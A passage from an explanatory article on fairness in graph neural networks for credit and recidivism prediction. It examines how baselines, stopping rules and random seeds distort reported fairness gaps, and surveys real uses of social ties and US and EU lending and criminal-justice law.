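where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the cosine compares their features without the sensitive attribute, and $\gamma$ applies only if they are in the same group. A cosine is never below −1, so any two people in different groups have at least a 27% chance of a link. Applied to the actual racial groups in the Recidivism graph, the formula would produce at least 24 million links between groups. The real graph has 149,049.

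The experiments may have included a step that the paper doesn't describe. If not, many predictions could have changed because the counterfactual graph was far denser, rather than because anyone's race was different. A cleaner test would change only the records and rerun Agarwal and colleagues' rule, but this would require the details missing from their description of it.

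## How evaluation choices decide which method looks fair

Approving everyone closes both group gaps, and on the German graph it still gives 70% accuracy and an F1 of 82.4. *Addressing Shortcomings in Fair Graph Learning Datasets* reports almost the same scores for FairGNN, the adversarial method, with 69.8% accuracy, an F1 of 82.1 and a parity gap of 1.8 points.

The resemblance is not a coincidence, because accuracy and F1 together reveal how many clients a model approved. With $T$ correct approvals and $E$ errors, F1 is $2T/(2T+E)$. The denominator equals the number of approvals plus the number of good risks, so with all quantities as fractions,

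$$\text{share approved} = \frac{1-\text{accuracy}}{1-F_1} - \text{share of good risks}$$

The next table applies this to the average scores Qian and colleagues published for the German graph, assuming 70% of the test clients are good risks.

| | Accuracy | F1 | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everyone | 70.0 | 82.4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| FairGNN | 69.8 | 82.1 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 99% |
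| MLP | 71.4 | 82.3 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 92% |
| NIFTY | 70.4 | 81.1 | 4.8 | 3.4 | 87% |
| GCN | 71.5 | 80.0 | 36.7 | 28.8 | 72% |
| GCN plus lottery | 70.1 | 82.3 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 99% |

FairGNN refuses so few clients that its average gap would stay below 5 points even if every refusal fell in the smaller group. The last row of the table shows the calculated effect of taking the ordinary GCN's decisions and approving 95% of the refused clients at random, which divides both gaps by 20. This random approval does at least as well as FairGNN on every measure in the table, so FairGNN's low gap on this graph is not evidence that it treats men and women more fairly in any useful sense. FairGNN also ranks clients worse than the GCN does, with an AUROC of 62.5 against 73.8.

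The lottery is a crude form of post-processing, which changes a trained model's decisions without changing the model. Castillo (2023), in *arpitdm/gnn_accuracy_fairness_tradeoff*, released code for a more serious comparison of two interventions, PFR-AX and PostProcess, with EDITS, NIFTY and a baseline called Unaware. The comparison uses the German and Credit datasets and two social networks.

Predicting the same outcome for everyone is also a strong baseline on Credit, with 77.9% accuracy. On Recidivism it reaches only 62.4%, while trained models usually exceed 80%, so a model that gives nearly everyone the same prediction is easier to spot there from its accuracy.

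### Three stopping rules, three gaps

Each round of training produces a slightly different model, so researchers need a rule for choosing which one to test. They apply the rule to validation data, which come from people outside the training and test sets. Qian and colleagues ran NIFTY with a GCN on the German graph and compared three rules. The last column again assumes that 70% of test clients are good risks.

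| Round kept | Accuracy | AUROC | Parity gap | Equal opportunity gap | Share approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gaps, among rounds above set levels of accuracy and AUROC | 69.2 | 62.0 | 2.6 | 0.6 | 95% |
| Lowest prediction error (loss) | 69.2 | 64.8 | 8.2 | 4.6 | 86% |
| Highest AUROC | 61.6 | 64.3 | 5.6 | 1.0 | 52% |

The rule for choosing which training round to keep changes the parity gap by a factor of three. In the NIFTY paper, Agarwal and colleagues kept the round with the lowest loss for NIFTY but the one with the highest AUROC for FairGNN. FairGNN's own code uses a rule that favors small parity gaps. Some of NIFTY's reported advantage may therefore come from the difference in selection rules.

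The rule mattered less on the larger graphs. NIFTY's parity gap ranged from 2.6 to 3.3 points on Recidivism and from 10.8 to 12.0 on Credit. On both, the lowest-loss rule gave a smaller gap than the rule designed to find small gaps, because a small gap on the validation data doesn't always carry over to the test data.

Qian and colleagues propose the same selection rule for every method. Among the rounds in which accuracy, AUROC and F1 all reach at least 90% of their best validation values, it keeps the one with the smallest sum of the two gaps. (The published procedure starts at 95% and lowers the threshold in steps, but it always continues to 90%, so only that level affects the result.) The rule treats all methods alike, but it favours models that approve everyone, because their gaps are zero, the smallest possible value. Such a model can still pass the AUROC threshold because it can give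 people different scores that are all above the cut-off.

This seems to have happened to the MLP on Credit. Its parity gap averaged 2.26 points over five runs, with a standard deviation of 4.51. Gaps can't be negative, so five runs can have a standard deviation twice their average only if four of them are zero, which makes the fifth about 11.3. The published average and standard deviation for accuracy also exactly match four runs at 77.9%, the score for predicting "no default" for everyone, and one at 73.0%.

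In the one run where the MLP's predictions varied between cardholders, its gap was therefore almost the same as the GCN's average of 11.5. The selection rule, rather than amplification by the links, probably explains the fivefold difference between the two models on Credit.

### Random seeds and small test groups

Most papers repeat each experiment three to five times with different random seeds. FairGNN's average gap of 1.8 points on German has a standard deviation of 3.2, which implies one run with a gap of about 8 points and others close to zero. A lender training one model could get either result.

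The spread over seeds can also understate the uncertainty. If every run uses the same test clients, the spread leaves out the variation that would come from testing on different clients. A test set made from a quarter of the German data has 250 people. About 78 of them are in the smaller group, and about 50 of those are good risks. One changed decision in that group moves the parity gap by about 1.3 points, and one changed decision about a good risk in that group moves the equal opportunity gap by about 2 points.

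If a model favours neither group and approves 70% of clients, it will still show an average parity gap of about 5 points by chance on a test set of this size. This random gap shrinks as the model approves more people, to an average of 2.4 points at 95% approval and 1.1 at 99%. Many published differences between methods on the German graph are smaller than this random gap.

### Ten methods under one protocol

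In *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared ten methods on seven graphs. They chose settings by validation loss and ran each method three times. Seven of the methods target group fairness. Two of these, FairWalk and CrossWalk, ignore people's features and represent each person using random walks along the graph's links. FairWalk adjusts the walks to balance the groups, while CrossWalk adjusts them to cross between groups.

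| | German: AUROC | German: parity gap | Credit: AUROC | Credit: parity gap | Recidivism: AUROC | Recidivism: parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 67.4 | 32.4 | 62.6 | 20.6 | 84.6 | 8.5 |
| FairWalk | 54.1 | 3.4 | 55.5 | 6.2 | 72.1 | 4.7 |
| CrossWalk | 51.4 | 0.4 | 54.5 | 6.4 | 82.9 | 5.1 |
| FairGNN | 52.9 | 14.2 | 56.7 | 2.5 | 92.9 | 7.5 |
| NIFTY | 62.9 | 0.3 | 61.9 | 12.5 | 85.6 | 7.9 |
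| EDITS | 60.0 | 0.2 | 61.1 | 10.7 | 92.3 | 7.4 |
| FairEdit | 56.3 | 3.2 | 62.5 | 2.0 | 82.0 | 7.4 |
| FairVGNN | 65.5 | 3.1 | 68.8 | 9.9 | 84.7 | 6.5 |

Dong and colleagues recommend FairWalk and CrossWalk to practitioners who care more about group gaps than accuracy. On the German graph, however, both methods rank clients little better than chance. CrossWalk's gap there is only 0.4 points, but random decisions would also produce a small gap. FairVGNN, which masks features, has the best record here. It narrowed the gap on all three graphs and never lost more than 2 points of AUROC, although its 70.1% accuracy on German is again what approving everyone would give.

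FairGNN's parity gap on the German credit graph is 14.2 points in this benchmark, but in other papers it ranges from 1.8 to about 38. Rankings of methods on this graph mean little when one method's results vary that widely.

The other three methods, InFoRM, REDRESS and GUIDE, target individual fairness, and each did best on the measure it was designed to optimise. On the German dataset, InFoRM cut the total difference between similar people's predictions from about 3,600 to 200, while AUROC fell from 69.7 to 63.6. REDRESS raised this total to 7,000 and GUIDE raised it to 6,400. A model that made the same prediction for everyone would score zero, so results on this measure should also be compared with the approve-everyone baseline.

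### How much depends on the method?

In *Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs*, Sasaki (2025) tested 96 combinations of method, GNN type and stopping rule. The graphs include Credit and Recidivism but not German. Sasaki then used Shapley values to divide the variation in the results among the three choices.

| Share of variation on Credit and Recidivism | Fairness method | Type of GNN | Stopping rule |
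|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 53.9% | 43.7% | 2.4% |
| Parity gap | 55.1% | 6.5% | 38.4% |
| Equal opportunity gap | 12.3% | 39.2% | 48.5% |

The stopping rule barely affected accuracy, but it accounted for four times as much of the variation in the equal opportunity gap as the fairness method did. When a paper compares a new method with older results obtained under a different stopping rule, the difference in fairness may come mostly from the rule.

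With a GCN and the most accurate round kept, the Credit results follow a simple pattern. (The published table appears to swap its F1 and AUROC rows, and the figures below assume so.)

| Credit | Accuracy | AUROC | Parity gap | Share predicted not to default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairDrop | 78.0 | 53.0 | 1.4 | 99.5% |
| Undersampling | 78.1 | 66.5 | 2.2 | 97.7% |
| No fairness method | 78.2 | 65.4 | 3.8 | 96.9% |
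| FairGNN | 78.3 | 64.7 | 4.0 | 96.8% |
| FairGB | 78.2 | 65.6 | 3.9 | 95.8% |
| FairSIN | 78.6 | 69.3 | 4.9 | 95.3% |
| NIFTY | 78.4 | 68.2 | 4.7 | 94.9% |

A model's fairness gap shrinks as it predicts the same outcome for more cardholders. Ranking the methods by fairness gives almost exactly the same order as ranking them by how rarely they predict a default. FairSIN and NIFTY look less fair than a model with no fairness method, but they are also the best at ranking cardholders by their risk of default.

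### A reproduction with almost perfect fairness

FairAC fills in missing features while an adversary tries to detect the sensitive attribute. De Jong and colleagues reran it with three seeds and largely confirmed the original results on social networks. On the larger Pokec sample, with region as the sensitive attribute, FairAC's parity gap was 0.6 points and a GCN's was 1.7, both at about 65% accuracy. The researchers needed the original code and help from FairAC's authors because the original paper left out the seeds and many training details.

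They then extended the test to Recidivism and found "almost perfect" fairness for every method. But the GCN's accuracy was 62.37%, exactly the share of people with the more common label. It had almost certainly given everyone the same prediction, so its tiny fairness gaps were a result of failed training. FairAC's accuracy was only slightly higher, at 63.0%.

Their experiment with age on Pokec shows how a threshold can produce the same outcome. They kept the fairest model whose accuracy and AUROC exceeded set minimums, then lowered the minimums. With minimums of 65% accuracy and 69 AUROC, FairAC's parity gap was 27.5 points. With minimums of 60% and 64, it was 17.1. With both at 50%, the gap was zero and accuracy was 53.59% in every run, the same as FairGNN's. The reported gap therefore depended on how poor a model the researchers were willing to accept.

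### Which methods hold up

Recidivism is the most useful of the three graphs for comparing methods, because giving everyone the same prediction lowers accuracy so much there. The table gives the parity gaps from the three comparisons in which the models learned to predict the label. The gap in the true labels is 7.5 points.

| Recidivism parity gap | Qian and colleagues | Dong and colleagues | Sasaki |
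|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GCN | 7.4 | 8.5 | 8.3 |
| FairGNN | 7.3 | 7.5 | 7.3 |
| NIFTY | 5.0 | 7.9 | 8.8 |
| FairVGNN | – | 6.5 | – |
| EDITS | – | 7.4 | – |
| FairDrop | – | – | 7.6 |
| FairSIN | – | – | 9.4 |
| FairGB | – | – | 10.3 |

FairGNN narrowed the gap in all three by at most about a point, without a meaningful loss of AUROC. NIFTY's one clear improvement came with a drop in AUROC from 88.8 to 81.3. FairSIN and FairGB, two of the newest methods, had larger gaps than the ordinary GCN, although FairSIN had reduced the gap from 6.9 to 4.6 in its own paper.

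FairGNN did much better on Qian and colleagues' two artificial graphs, where about half of the people have each label. It cut the parity gap from 11.0 points to 1.8 on one and from 22.0 to 1.2 on the other, while accuracy fell by only 2 and 4 points. NIFTY widened the gaps to 15.8 and 31.9. On the altered Recidivism graph, however, FairGNN reduced the gap only from 10.0 to 9.3.

Some of this evidence comes from the methods' own designers. Suhang Wang, who co-designed FairGNN, also worked on Qian and colleagues' tests. Yushun Dong and Jundong Li, two of FairVGNN's designers, worked on the only one of these benchmarks that includes FairVGNN, so its good record there is not independent support. The clearest independent support for FairGNN comes from Dong and colleagues and from Sasaki, who both measured a reduction of about one point on Recidivism.

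### When the baselines are wrong

Errors in code can also decide which method looks best. In *Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) reran a study of link prediction, in which a model ranks pairs of people by how likely they are to be linked. The study introduced MORAL, which reorders the ranking so that pairs within each group and pairs across groups appear in the same proportions as in the graph. The released code calculated those proportions from people's labels instead of their groups, and the procedure for splitting the data was missing.

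With a corrected version, MORAL still kept the proportions close to their targets on German and Credit, and 95% and 100% of its top 1,000 pairs, respectively, were real links. But the competing methods improved much more. On German, FairAdj's share of real links rose from 54% to 99%, so it now beat MORAL on accuracy and matched it on fairness. These results don't concern loan decisions, and predicting links in a similarity graph mostly means rediscovering the rule that created them.

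### What a fairness certificate covers

Some methods offer a mathematical guarantee instead of a test result. *Certified Defense on the Fairness of Graph Neural Networks* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced ELEGANT, which protects a trained GNN against data tampering meant to make its decisions less fair. It guarantees, with high probability, that the gap on a given test set stays below a chosen threshold as long as the tampering stays within a budget. The budget limits how many links the attacker can add or remove and how far they can change the features, and it covers only a designated set of vulnerable people.

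ELEGANT makes many copies of the graph with random noise in those people's features and links, and checks how often the gap stays below the threshold. If the noise in the features has standard deviation $\sigma$ and a share $p$ of the copies pass, the gap check tolerates feature changes of total size up to

$$\epsilon = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and $p = 99\%$, this is 1.16. The full method takes the smallest such value over many noisy versions of the links, then outputs the predictions with the smallest gap among the versions that pass.

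With a GCN, ELEGANT could certify 93% to 96% of randomly drawn test sets on the three standard graphs. It also lowered the parity gap from 37.4 points to 3.5 on German, from 11.1 to 7.3 on Credit and from 10.1 to 9.6 on Recidivism. Part of this reduction probably comes from picking the predictions with the smallest gap on the test set itself. On German, accuracy was only 58.2%, well below the 70% that approving everyone would achieve.

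How much a certificate guarantees depends on its threshold. In the attack experiments, the threshold was 50% above the ordinary GCN's gap, so a model with a gap of 20 points would be certified to stay below 30. The guarantee rules out a large deterioration from limited tampering, but it doesn't make the original gap acceptable or cover next year's applicants or errors in the recorded groups and labels.

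## Real ties in lending and criminal justice, and the law on using them

Lenddo, which began lending in the Philippines in 2011, looked at applicants' social-media contacts, and the Chinese score Sesame Credit includes a person's connections as one of its five factors. Scoring applicants by whom they befriend or pay may lead them to change those ties.

*Credit Scoring with Social Network Data* (Wei, Yildirim and colleagues, 2016) analyses the practice mathematically. In the model, people who want better scores form fewer ties and prefer partners like themselves. This can make scores more accurate, but it may also split the network into separate clusters. The threat of exclusion gives people with poor credit a reason to improve it. The model shows the possible direction of these effects but does not estimate their size among real borrowers.

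The earlier example of eight applicants shows how such choices could divide groups. C, in group 0, has links to A, B and G and scores 5.25. If C drops G, C's only neighbour in group 1, C's score rises to 6.00. B also gains by dropping F, B's only neighbour in group 1. If both do so, the share of links within groups rises from 60% to 75%, although neither cares about group membership. If A instead drops C, A's score rises from 6.25 to 7.00, but C's falls from 5.25 to 4.33, and the lender refuses C, who would have repaid.

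Payments are another kind of observed tie. In *Towards Fair Financial Services for All* (2023), Song, Zhang and King designed a graph neural network for transaction networks that change over time, to treat similar customers alike. This goal suits a bank that doesn't know its customers' race or gender, but it requires a measure of similarity, since a payment between two customers doesn't show that they are alike. Salganik and colleagues object that existing methods for individual fairness on graphs need that measure for every pair of nodes. A bank with a million customers has about 500 billion pairs.

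The FairExpand method starts from a limited set of customer pairs already rated as similar. It trains a GNN to treat the customers in each pair alike, uses the resulting vectors to predict other similar pairs, and repeats. It also adds some random pairs to reach customers who weren't in any rated pair, but these can join customers who aren't alike. Any prejudice in the first ratings can also spread to the predicted pairs.

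### An audit of default predictions

*Relational Graph Modeling for Credit Default Prediction* (Yang and Vasistha, 2026) contains the most detailed published audit of a GNN on a lender's own records. It uses 307,511 applications to Home Credit, an international consumer lender, of which about 8% ended in default. The graph has about 31 million nodes, including applicants, earlier loans, credit-bureau records and instalments. They are connected by more than 50 million links, which come from the lender's database rather than a similarity calculation.

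However, none of these links joins two people. Each loan or payment record belongs to one applicant, so message passing gathers only that applicant's own history. The study therefore can't show whether ties between borrowers reveal which groups they belong to or widen the gaps between those groups.

The graph alone added little accuracy. GraphSAGE reached an AUROC of 74.0, compared with 73.9 for logistic regression and 76.9 for LightGBM, a model built from decision trees. LightGBM achieved the best result, 78.2, when it used the vectors from a more elaborate GNN as extra features.

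Yang and Vasistha audited two versions of GraphSAGE by gender and age. They first trained the second version to recognise the same customer in two damaged copies of the graph, with 20% of features masked and 20% of links removed, and then trained it to predict defaults. The table shows the share of people each version flagged as likely to default. The default rates are calculated from the published error rates.

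| | Default rate | Flagged, ordinary | Flagged, pretrained | Repayers flagged, ordinary | Repayers flagged, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 7% | 31.7% | 34.7% | 29.2% | 32.8% |
| Men | 10% | 38.9% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 40.8% |
| Youngest | 12% | 54.9% | 73.2% | 51.6% | 71.3% |
| Middle | 9% | 36.0% | 42.9% | 33.0% | 40.7% |
| Oldest | 6% | 22.5% | 14.4% | 20.6% | 13.3% |

The gap in wrongly predicted defaults is much larger by age than by gender. The ordinary version predicts default for over half of the youngest applicants who would repay, but only a fifth of the oldest. This gap among repayers is 31.0 points by age and 6.3 by gender. It corresponds to the equal opportunity gap for loan approvals because a positive prediction means default in this study. Pretraining the model to ignore random damage to the data raised the age gap to 58.0 points and lowered AUROC to 68.0.

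The percentage-point gaps look worse partly because the cut-off is so strict that the model flags about a third of applicants, when only 8% default. In relative terms, the ordinary version flags the youngest applicants 2.4 times as often as the oldest, and the youngest default about twice as often. It flags men 1.2 times as often as women, although men default about 1.5 times as often.

Yang and Vasistha had no fairness results for LightGBM or for the combined model, so there is no baseline for judging how the graph affects fairness. A lender would most likely want the combined model, and its graph features changed scores most for applicants with sparse or complex credit histories. Younger people often have short histories, so an audit of this model by age would be especially useful. No lender that scores people with a graph neural network is known to have published how its decisions differ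 by race, gender or age.

### Chicago's Strategic Subject List

The best-documented use of observed ties in criminal justice is the Strategic Subject List, which Chicago police used to rank people by their risk of shooting someone or being shot. Its early version linked people whom police had arrested for the same incident, and counted the homicide victims among a person's co-arrestees and among those people's co-arrestees. This resembles two rounds of message passing with sum aggregation but no trained weights.

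Such links do carry information about violence. Green, Horel and Papachristos (2017), in *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence in Chicago*, studied 138,163 people in a co-arrest network. They attributed 63% of 11,123 shootings to contagion, meaning that a link to a victim temporarily raised a person's own risk of being shot.

*Predictions Put into Practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated a 2013 pilot of the programme, in which police referred the 426 people then on the list to local commanders for preventive action. Compared with similar people who weren't on the list, they were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. One explanation is that police used the list to look for suspects. If so, the list helped create the arrest records that a later model would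 learn from.

A later version of the list covered nearly 400,000 people and used eight attributes, including age at the latest arrest and earlier arrests for violence and drugs. It did not use race, sex or co-arrest links. The police stopped using the risk scores in 2019. In a 2020 review, Chicago's inspector general called the scores unreliable and warned that they could penalise people for arrests that never led to a conviction. Neither evaluation measured whether errors were more common for one racial group, so the list is evidence about the use of real ties but not about the fairness gaps they produce.

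### What arrest records measure

Arrests depend on police decisions as well as on offending. Suppose 20% of people in each of two districts commit an offence, and police arrest a quarter of the offenders in one district and half in the other. The records then show offending rates of 5% and 10%. A model that predicts every arrest correctly has an equal opportunity gap of zero on those records, but it flags 25% of the actual offenders in one district and 50% in the other.

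Co-arrest links have the same problem. If police in the second district are also twice as likely to solve crimes that people commit together, its residents acquire twice as many such links for the same behaviour. A model that adds up the records of a person's neighbours in the graph then counts the extra policing twice, because the person has more neighbours and those neighbours have more arrests.

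Lum and Isaac (2016) showed a similar effect in *To Predict and Serve?* by running a place-based policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. The algorithm would have directed police towards Black residents at about twice the rate for White residents, although estimated drug use was similar in both groups.

Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021) argue in *It's COMPASlicated* that datasets built for pretrial risk assessment are a poor basis for comparing fairness methods. The datasets' labels contain measurement errors and biases, and judges use their discretion in applying the scores, so equalising a model's predictions does not necessarily equalise what happens to defendants. If the Recidivism graph does come from North Carolina's prison records, its label records returns to prison, which depend on decisions by prosecutors, judges and parole officers as well as police.

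No court is known to use a graph neural network to decide on bail, sentences or parole, but some consider social ties in a simpler form. COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment used in several US states, includes questions about whether a defendant's friends have been arrested. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing as long as the scores don't determine the sentence. It also accepted the tool's use of gender, reasoning that this improved accuracy.

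### What US lenders may ask and use

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits US lenders from discriminating on grounds including race, religion, sex and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer credit, implements it through Regulation B. The CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information* generally bars lenders from asking about the race, colour, religion, national origin or sex of an applicant "or any other person", so the restriction also covers the applicant's neighbours in a graph. Lenders may request information about a spouse only in certain cases, such as when the spouse will use the account or share liability for the debt.

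The list of forbidden questions does not include age, and it has exceptions for the other attributes. Many lenders must collect race, ethnicity and sex for home loans. Similar rules for small-business loans have a compliance date of January 1, 2028, according to KPMG's *CFPB final rules Regulation B Section 1071 and disparate impact liability*. A lender may also ask applicants for these details to test its own compliance, but it must tell them that answering is voluntary.

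Under the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), lenders can't use self-test data to evaluate creditworthiness, and age is the only prohibited ground they can use as a variable in a credit score. The scoring system must be statistically sound and can't count an elderly applicant's age against them. A US lender could therefore lawfully treat being under 25 as a sign of risk. Researchers try to remove this kind of difference from the Credit graph.

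These rules exclude fairness methods that need each applicant's race or sex to compute a score. They can also forbid the fairer of two scores. In the credit-bureau example, the counterfactually fair score adds 2 points for members of group 1 to cancel the bureau's error. If the groups are racial, a US lender can't add those points, but it can use the uncorrected marks.

| When the method needs race or sex | Examples | Position of a US lender |
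|---|---|---|
| To score each applicant | NIFTY, FMP, GMMD, FairProp | Can't use either as a variable |
| Only to train the model | FairVGNN, GRAFair, BeMap, FairGB | Usually lacks the data, and faces legal risk if it uses data collected for another purpose |
| Never, but infers a substitute | fair GNN-WOD | Has the data, but the substitute might count as an intentional proxy |
| Never | Grad2Fair, FairExpand | Faces no obstacle from the limits on collection |

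### Disparate impact after the 2026 rule

Until July 2026, Regulation B recognised disparate impact, also called the effects test. A lending practice that was neutral on its face could be unlawful if it disproportionately hurt a protected group, even if the lender didn't intend to discriminate. The lender could defend the practice by showing that it met a legitimate business need that no less harmful practice could reasonably meet as well.

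This test gave lenders a reason to measure the statistical parity gap and look for models that narrowed it. If the lender in the Home Credit audit refused everyone the ordinary GraphSAGE flagged, it would approve 45% of the youngest applicants and 78% of the oldest. The ratio is 0.58, well below the 0.8 that US employment regulators treat as a warning sign. For men and women, the ratio is 0.89. A difference in default rates could help justify such a gap, but a debiased model with the same accuracy and a smaller gap would weaken that defence.

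The CFPB removed the effects test in the rule it published on April 22, 2026. The agency mainly argued that ECOA prohibits discrimination without mentioning effects, whereas the Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race. Opponents replied that Congress had endorsed the test in committee reports and that several courts had accepted it. Most of the roughly 64,500 comments opposed the proposal. Many commenters argued that the test is especially important for AI models, where intent is hard to prove. The CFPB answered that the test could burden developers and discourage uses of AI that expand access to credit.

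Under the CFPB's current interpretation of ECOA, neutral criteria can violate the law only if they are proxies that a lender designed or applied intending to advantage or disadvantage a protected group. An ordinary GNN that widens a racial gap through its links would probably not violate ECOA under this interpretation, because nobody intended the result. A method that infers race to equalise approvals is at greater risk, because it deliberately creates a proxy and uses it to change who gets credit. The CFPB also declined requests to confirm that lenders may still estimate applicants' demographics to check their own compliance.

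The flip rate is the research measure closest to this idea of discrimination, because it tests whether changing the recorded attribute changes a decision. Deleting the attribute column guarantees a perfect flip rate, so a model could have low legal risk under ECOA and still have a large gap in approvals between groups.

The rule has been in force since July 21, 2026, but two lawsuits challenge it. The first was filed in Washington, D.C. in May, and its plaintiffs include companies that help lenders find and reduce bias in credit models, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy groups and private companies file lawsuit against revised ECOA rule* (2026). They didn't ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, Consumer Finance Monitor reports. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community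 developers filed the second lawsuit on October 29 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

Even a victory for the plaintiffs might not revive federal enforcement soon. The CFPB had told Congress before the rule took effect that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement (Venable, 2026, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and some states allow such claims under their own laws. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance affirming that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). A lender that offers both mortgages and credit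 cards may therefore have to measure the effects of its mortgage model but not its credit card model.

### The EU's rules on credit and reoffending

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those that detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination and take steps to correct them. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups and doesn't specify whether to use statistical parity, equal opportunity or counterfactual fairness.

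These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. It entered into force on July 27, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, lists credit scoring among the uses whose deadline moved to December 2, 2027. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, gives the same date for all the high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, which also covers some assessments of reoffending.

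European lenders have a clearer legal route to correcting racial bias. EU privacy law specially protects data on ethnic origin, but the original AI Act already let developers of high-risk systems process it when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The Omnibus extends the legal basis for some bias-detection work, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Data on age and gender do not have this special protection, so lenders can use them to audit for bias under the ordinary privacy rules.

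A method that needs the attribute only during training, such as FairVGNN, fits these rules better than one that needs it to score each applicant. Using a customer's ethnicity or gender to decide on a loan could be direct discrimination. EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination by ethnicity and gender in access to services, so a neutral model with unequal effects needs a justification. Group gaps therefore matter in the EU even when a model's flip rate is zero.

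The Act goes further in criminal justice, where since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that rely solely on profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime when that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts. Police may also use systems that use more than profiling to assess the risk of offending or reoffending, but these are high-risk and will be subject to the duties that begin in December 2027.

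A model that predicted who would commit a crime using only people's arrest records and co-arrest links would probably fall under the ban. The ban applies regardless of the size of the gap between groups, so debiasing the model would not make it lawful.
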